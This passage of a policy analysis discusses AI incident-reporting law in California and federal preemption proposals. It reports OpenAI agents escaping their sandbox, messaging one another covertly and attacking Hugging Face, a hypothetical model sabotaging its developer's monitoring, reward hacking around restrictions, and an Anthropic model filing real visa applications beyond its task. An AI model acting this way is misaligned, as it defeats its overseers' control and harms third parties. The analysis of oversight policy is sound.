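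Two of the amended categories clearly apply, and neither requires an estimate of catastrophic risk. LawAI prefers observable events because a developer can establish whether its model left a sandbox, but cannot say with confidence whether the escape "materially increased" the chance of a disaster. That uncertainty also makes it hard for the state to show that a company should have reported an incident.

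A company might still avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them, so LawAI would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them. The breach supports this requirement well. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks. Agents had been communicating through an internal software repository since May and had caused an outage there in early July. If OpenAI had noticed the messages, and if they circumvented controls meant to keep the agents apart, the amended law could have required a report about two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

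OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, but it wanted a narrower trigger. Its version would cover models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says the proposal concerned incidents in which a model could get past another company's security *and* compromise that company's confidential information. This would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but it would not cover a model that escaped its sandbox and sabotaged only its own developer's monitoring, which the state would have good reason to want to know about.

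The narrower trigger has an advantage because LawAI's could produce very many reports. OpenAI's technical report describes reward hacking, in which a model scores well by means its designers did not intend, as a common problem in training and evaluations. Reward hacking sometimes involves getting around a restriction. If every file permission counts as one of the "developer's controls", a single training run could generate more reports of critical safety incidents than Cal OES could read. An employee who opened a file of unreleased weights without permission would also trigger a report. LawAI does not say how serious a circumvention must be. The definition would work better if it covered only controls that confine a model, monitor it or let the developer shut it down.

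### New categories and near misses

The second recommendation would let Cal OES add categories of incident by regulation. LawAI proposes this because capabilities can change quickly and unpredictably, as the Hugging Face breach showed, while each change to a statute needs a new bill. However, LawAI does not propose letting Cal OES narrow a category that produces thousands of trivial reports.

The next step is to attach the reporting duty to the developer instead of to the frontier model. Matias and Zhang (2026) go further in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's rules that calls for independent incident reporting on open models and AI agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that spreads between devices and adapts its strategy along the way. Even under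 LawAI's amendments, California would learn of such a worm only if it ran on a frontier developer's model and that developer found out.

The fourth recommendation would require developers to report near misses, along with any other incident that in their own opinion bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. This catch-all still relies on subjective judgment, which LawAI has just rejected in the existing law, but it depends only on what the company believes, which the company is in a position to know. Under the existing law, a company has to judge whether an event really did increase catastrophic risk, and it may get that wrong in good faith.

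One episode shows where a catch-all could be useful. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form found the real one online when the copy failed to load. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. This was not really a cyberattack, and it may not have circumvented any control, but Anthropic reported it to the government anyway. Under LawAI's proposal, Anthropic would also have had to tell California if it thought the episode mattered to public safety or national security.

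The catch-all would be hard to enforce against a less forthcoming company, because the state would have to prove what the company's staff thought at the time. "Near miss" is also undefined. LawAI has argued elsewhere that European law should cover near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk, but using that wording in California would restore the uncertainty LawAI wants to remove.

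### Who would investigate

LawAI would also give Cal OES the power to compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, examine the systems involved with outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. California's Department of Justice and other agencies already have general investigative powers, but LawAI considers them insufficient for this purpose. The new powers would make the catch-all somewhat easier to enforce, since internal messages could show that staff had considered an unreported incident serious.

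In his article on GAAIA, Bullock himself questioned whether New York and Illinois had the capacity to supervise complex technical work at companies based elsewhere. Distance is less of a problem for California, which is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to Newsom's order. But California may still lack expertise, because Cal OES is an emergency management agency. LawAI proposes using outside experts but does not say who would pay them. California could charge large developers, as New York does to cover the cost of its scheme. It could also use the independent verification organisations that a new state law provides for, although the Government Operations Agency has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving them.

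GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, would require an independent investigation after a sufficiently serious incident or near miss. LawAI would leave the decision to Cal OES, which might seldom use the power if it is short of staff. Kara also wants governments to try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. LawAI's European article suggests the same idea, citing aviation, but its California proposal does not include it. The omission is significant because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so a frank incident report may give the Attorney General the evidence for a penalty.

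### Risk reports and sharing

The internal-use summaries that large developers already send Cal OES cover only the assessments they choose to conduct, so a company can limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly. LawAI proposes replacing the summaries with quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk and on automated AI research. The reports would cover internal deployment and non-public access programmes. A developer would have to disclose any finding that a model had reached, or was likely to reach, a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. If a risk rose substantially above the last reported level, the developer would have 24 hours to report the increase.

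The last recommendation would let Cal OES share incident and risk reports with the federal government, and with other states' agencies under equivalent confidentiality protections. Cal OES could also send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same vulnerability and publish anonymised findings, urgently where necessary. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a commercial product for storing software packages. Any other laboratory using Artifactory would have wanted to know at once.

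Wider sharing also creates risks. An attacker could use a report on an unrepaired flaw to exploit it, and every additional recipient could leak the report. Anonymity offers little protection because so few companies train frontier models that a competitor could often guess which one an alert described. LawAI's condition of equivalent confidentiality addresses other states' public records laws, but not competitors. An alert to developers could reduce the danger by describing only the flaw and its repair, not the model or the company.

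### What the state has proposed since

Like LawAI, the Government Operations Agency recommends that California expand incident reporting, in recommendations Newsom released on November 18. According to the governor's announcement, the recommendations would also require companies to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The announcement does not define the new reportable incidents.

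The federal government is also setting up its own reporting process. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new AI task force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer.

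## Federal preemption of the state laws

California's reporting process can run alongside a federal one, but preemption would replace it. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject altogether. Since May 2025, members of Congress and President Trump have tried several times to displace state AI laws.

Bullock does not object to preemption in principle. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) writes that frontier AI development is largely a matter of interstate commerce, so in an ideal world the federal government would do most of the regulating. His objections concern how much state law Congress would remove and what it would offer in return.

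### The moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a tax-and-spending bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The moratorium would have made SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which were still bills, unenforceable until 2035 without replacing them with federal duties. Its supporters later cut the term to five years and applied it only to states that accepted a share of $500 million in new broadband funding. California and New York could then have kept their laws by refusing the money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

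On November 20, 2025, congressional Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws, through the annual defence bill. They had not published their text when Bullock wrote, but he thought it might resemble the moratorium. If so, it would have blocked SB 53 weeks before the law took effect. Congress left preemption out of the final bill. This was the second failed attempt that year, according to WilmerHale's *White House Issues “One Rule” Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025).

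Bullock argues against both attempts mainly from history. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it barred states from regulating "rates, routes, or services" but left in place their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else. By then, the federal and state governments had both been regulating aviation for decades. Electricity reached American homes in the 1880s, but Congress did not divide authority over interstate power sales until 1935. Nobody could have divided it sensibly in 1890, because the long-distance transmission that made the division necessary had not yet spread.

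He therefore concludes that Congress should displace only narrow, well-understood categories of state law, and only after deciding how it wants to regulate the subject itself. The scope of preemption should match the scope of the new federal policy. For example, a federal bill with transparency duties and whistleblower protections could displace SB 53's transparency duties (section 2) and employee protections (section 4). If Congress wants no regulation in some area, it should decide that openly. Preemption should also be brief. Bullock thinks even three years may be too long, since OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years before he wrote.

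He concedes that under this approach some bad state laws would take effect before Congress removed them, and that a polarised Congress may struggle to pass one narrow bill after another. The historical cases show that early guesses go wrong, but they are weaker evidence that AI will allow time for the same slow correction, because the technologies involved matured over decades.

### What a president can do without Congress

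Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that a president can use an executive order to announce policy and direct federal officials, but generally not to override state law. This order did not purport to do so, and SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks later.

Trump instead told officials to pressure the states. The Department of Justice was to create a task force to sue them, the Department of Commerce was to list "onerous" state laws, and other agencies were to look for grants they could withhold. A draft leaked in November had criticised SB 53 by name, but the signed version did not mention it. Bullock thought this change made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that the administration would target SB 53 and similar laws such as the RAISE Act.

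The main argument available to the task force was the dormant Commerce Clause. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive dormant Commerce Clause challenges unless they purposely favour local businesses over out-of-state ones. SB 53 does not purposely favour Californian businesses, and many of the companies it burdens are Californian. In Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025), Jed Stiglitz, director of Cornell's Center for Law and AI, also thought the argument required discrimination between states.

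Supporters of a challenge prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which courts can still strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that proposals such as the RAISE Act are unlikely to provide much safety. Bullock answers that this is a policy judgment for New York's legislature to make. The law struck down in *Pike* required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona, and the Court distinguished it from safety legislation. In November, Bullock (2025) called the commerce argument "legally meritless" in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*. In December he called it "legally dubious" but still expected the frontier safety laws to survive.

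Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, probably including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. An agency can preempt state law only with authority from Congress, and the FCC's authority covers telecommunications. Bullock cites Lawrence Spiwak, who firmly supports preemption but called FCC preemption of state AI laws "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

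Bullock considers the threat to withhold funding the most effective part of the order. More than $21 billion in broadband money was potentially at stake. States could argue that Congress never authorised officials to withhold it over AI laws, but the broadband statute makes those officials' decisions unusually hard to challenge. Even a state that eventually won might wait years for its money. California and New York can afford that risk better than a small rural state, so the threat probably does more to deter other states from copying SB 53 than to make California abandon it.

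### "Generally applicable" laws

Preemption proposals usually exempt "generally applicable" laws, and their supporters cite the exemption as proof that states would keep important powers. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock, 2025) finds little agreement on what the phrase means. At a minimum, it describes a law that does not single out AI. SB 53 probably fails that test because it creates new duties specifically for AI companies, and the RAISE Act probably fails it for the same reason.

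Other laws are harder to classify. Tennessee's ELVIS Act prohibits using any technology to reproduce an artist's voice without permission, but legislators passed it because of AI. A court could call it general because of its wording or specific because of its purpose. An older law that was never meant for AI might still burden it more than other technologies. LawAI found no earlier cases that would settle these questions, and Bullock expects courts to disagree. A state would therefore have to enforce such a law for years without knowing whether it was valid.

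### GAAIA's three-year bar

Unlike the earlier attempts, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA) offers substantial federal regulation in exchange for preemption. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would bar states, for three years after enactment, from enforcing a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development includes setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning a model, and deciding before deployment whether it is safe enough to release. The draft exempts generally applicable laws, common-law claims such as product liability, and rules about what happens once a model is deployed.

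No existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating", so Bullock compares them with phrases that courts have already interpreted. "Relating to" is broader and covers any state law that refers to the federal subject or has a connection to it. "Expressly regulates", from the CAN-SPAM Act on junk email, is narrower. It calls for a facial test, in which a court checks whether the state law regulates the forbidden subject by name in its text. Under a functional test, the court looks at what the law makes people do, regardless of its wording.

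Bullock expects courts to apply a functional test to GAAIA, and his main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for the operation of slaughterhouses. California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk (Bullock mistakenly describes them as inhumanely raised) and defended the ban as a rule about sales. The Supreme Court held that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" and was preempted. If the ban had stood, any state could have regulated slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in ways it disliked.

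| Federal wording | State laws displaced | SB 53 | Child-safety chatbot law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Relating to" AI development | Any with a connection or reference to it | Displaced | Probably displaced |
| "Specifically regulating" model development, read functionally | Those that mainly regulate model development in practice | Displaced | Displaced if operators can comply only by changing how a model is trained |
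| "Expressly regulates" model development | Those whose text regulates it | Displaced | Survives if it addresses only chatbot operators |

Every version would preempt SB 53. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois statute among the laws GAAIA would "federalize". The draft's text is slightly less clear, because some of SB 53's duties apply to models already in use. California could argue that reporting an incident with a released model is a post-deployment activity and therefore exempt, although the sponsors plainly intend otherwise.

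The main dispute is over whether GAAIA would preempt state chatbot laws. Bullock says it "might (or might not)" preempt laws such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which regulates the companies that operate chatbots. If retraining the model were the only realistic way for an operator to meet a child-safety rule, a court might treat the rule as a command to the developer, as in *National Meat*.

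*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, argues that he overstates GAAIA's bar on state laws by repeatedly writing "AI development" where GAAIA refers to the development of an AI *model*. Few companies train frontier models, but many build products on them. Idaho's chatbot law requires disclosures, privacy tools and protocols for suicidal users, all of which an operator can provide with filters, account settings and human review. The law also protects a model's developer from liability when another company's chatbot service violates it.

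The reply is convincing about Idaho. It also weakens Bullock's claim that GAAIA would "almost certainly" preempt Texas's AI law, which does not let the state seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. The functional test would matter more for a stricter chatbot law. If a state required a failure rate too low for any filter to achieve, operators would need a differently trained model, and the law would be at risk of preemption. Even then, *National Meat* would be an imperfect precedent, because the federal meat statute was broader than GAAIA, as Bullock acknowledges, and had no comparable exemption for what happens after deployment.

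### What the states would get in return

Bullock would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress replaces only the state laws on frontier transparency, incident reporting and audits, each with a strong federal version. He calls this "a very reasonable compromise" and thinks most of the AI safety community would support or at least tolerate it. He suggests that GAAIA's sponsors amend the bill to say so if they believe it already does this.

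Trahan's own list shows that GAAIA would also preempt AB 2013, a California law that makes model developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. The federal transparency duties would apply only to frontier developers, and the federal watermarking standards would be voluntary. Even SB 53 is not fully matched. GAAIA adds a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, so a company that trains huge models but earns little could escape duties it now has in California.

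For the largest companies, though, the federal rules would be much stronger. The Commerce Department could set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of safety frameworks and model cards, which would address Bullock's complaint that SB 53 allows vague ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that now works on voluntary standards, would license auditors and could revoke their licences. It would also have to write rules on conflicts of interest and on what an audit must cover at minimum. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, auditors would assess whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Illinois's audits check only compliance. Fines for breaking the transparency rules could reach $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could help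 enforce them.

Under the draft, CAISI could penalise a company for refusing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but Bullock finds no clear penalty for a company that is told its safeguards are inadequate and does nothing. Trahan's office has signalled that it may be willing to fix this important gap and the weak whistleblower section.

### Federal capacity and future state laws

Bullock's argument for federal action depends more on the agency that would administer these duties than on the duties themselves. He thinks AI could create extremely serious national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two, and that only the federal government would have the money, expertise and constitutional authority to handle them. Because an agency cannot acquire technical staff and regulatory experience in a few months, he thinks Congress should start building it now. GAAIA authorises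 $100 million a year for CAISI, whose current appropriation is $15 million, and would let it pay technical experts above the normal federal salary scale.

The government's treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 illustrates the alternative. The administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it for everyone. Bullock objects that, whether or not the danger justified this, officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

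GAAIA does not guarantee that the Commerce Department will use its powers well. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical about AI safety, but Bullock would still like the legal powers to exist in case there is the political will to use them later. That is a reasonable argument for giving the federal government these powers, but a weaker one for preempting state laws in exchange, because an unenthusiastic department could delay its rules while the states remained barred from making theirs.

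Bullock worries most that preemption would block the laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He sees SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's statute as foundations for later laws. As models become more capable and their risks harder to deny, he expects states to enact measures that were politically impossible in 2026. States have also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so preemption could leave the country stuck with a "good-but-ultimately-inadequate" framework indefinitely.

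In November 2026, California officials recommended containment and shutdown protocols. If Congress had enacted GAAIA in summer 2026, the state probably could not have applied them to a model in training until mid-2029.

Trahan's office defends the three-year limit as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged". The states would regain their powers unless Congress acted to keep the bar in place. Bullock would presumably reply, as he did in 2025, that three years is a long time in AI. Overall, he thinks that GAAIA contains by far the best federal framework anyone has publicly introduced, but that enacting it as written would do more harm than good.

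### One national standard, or no deal

Obernolte and Trahan argue that AI risks "don't stop at state lines", according to DLA Piper. Trahan's office promises "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers". Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes Trump's demand for "one Federal Standard" instead of a "patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes".

The patchwork of state laws is not yet much of a problem for frontier developers. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the three state laws as substantially identical, and a company can meet all the states' reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one. The case for a national standard becomes stronger if states impose incompatible rules on how companies train models, since a company cannot easily train a separate frontier model for each state.

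Opponents see little reason to bargain. A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and, according to Jung, cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue. State lawmakers fear losing the power to deal with AI's worst effects, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). They can point out that the states already have working laws, while GAAIA's benefits depend on rules that federal officials have not yet written.

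Bullock agrees with the opponents about the draft's preemption, but he wants them to help improve the draft or offer a serious alternative. Without legislation, he argues, the executive branch will keep making decisions case by case, as it did with Fable. He asks critics who consider GAAIA too weak which bill is strong enough, since most of the federal proposals he has seen would convene discussions or create voluntary schemes.

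### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte introduced part of the draft as a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Trahan is among its cosponsors. The bill is H.R. 9925, and Obernolte promised "clear rules of the road" for developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

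The bill comes much closer to the exchange Bullock said he would accept. It would replace state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting with federal rules on the same subjects. It exempts state laws that protect minors, which should remove most of the dispute about chatbots. It also restores duties for companies that train models above 10^26 FLOP but have little revenue. It contains no whistleblower protections, but those in SB 53 would probably survive because they fall outside the three subjects the bill preempts.

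Bullock's worry about future laws would partly remain. California could not adopt LawAI's wider definition of a reportable incident, and New York could not use its rulemaking power to demand more detailed frameworks. The bar also appears to have no expiry date, so states would not automatically regain these powers after three years. A containment requirement like the one California officials have recommended would be more likely to survive under this bill than under GAAIA, because such a requirement is not primarily a transparency, audit or reporting rule.

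Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have advanced to a vote since, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. GAAIA still appears to be a discussion draft. When Bullock wrote in December 2025, he knew of no company that had challenged the most notable state AI laws in court. In autumn 2026, SB 53 was still in force and the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect.

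### How SB 53 can accept federal reporting

SB 53 already offers a way to avoid duplicate incident reports without preemption. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated federal standard, California will treat it as complying with the state's reporting duty for as long as it follows that standard. The federal standard does not have to require a report to California. But if the developer violates the federal standard, it also violates SB 53, and California can seek a penalty.

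GAAIA's reporting deadlines match California's, so its rules might qualify if they covered similar events. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline is stricter. The White House's planned reporting process could also qualify if officials put it into a regulation or guidance document with equivalent standards.

The arrangement covers only incident reporting, so a company would still have to publish its safety framework under California law. It also preserves a remedy that preemption would remove. If federal officials later weakened their standard below California's, Cal OES would have to revoke the designation, and developers would again have to report to the state.
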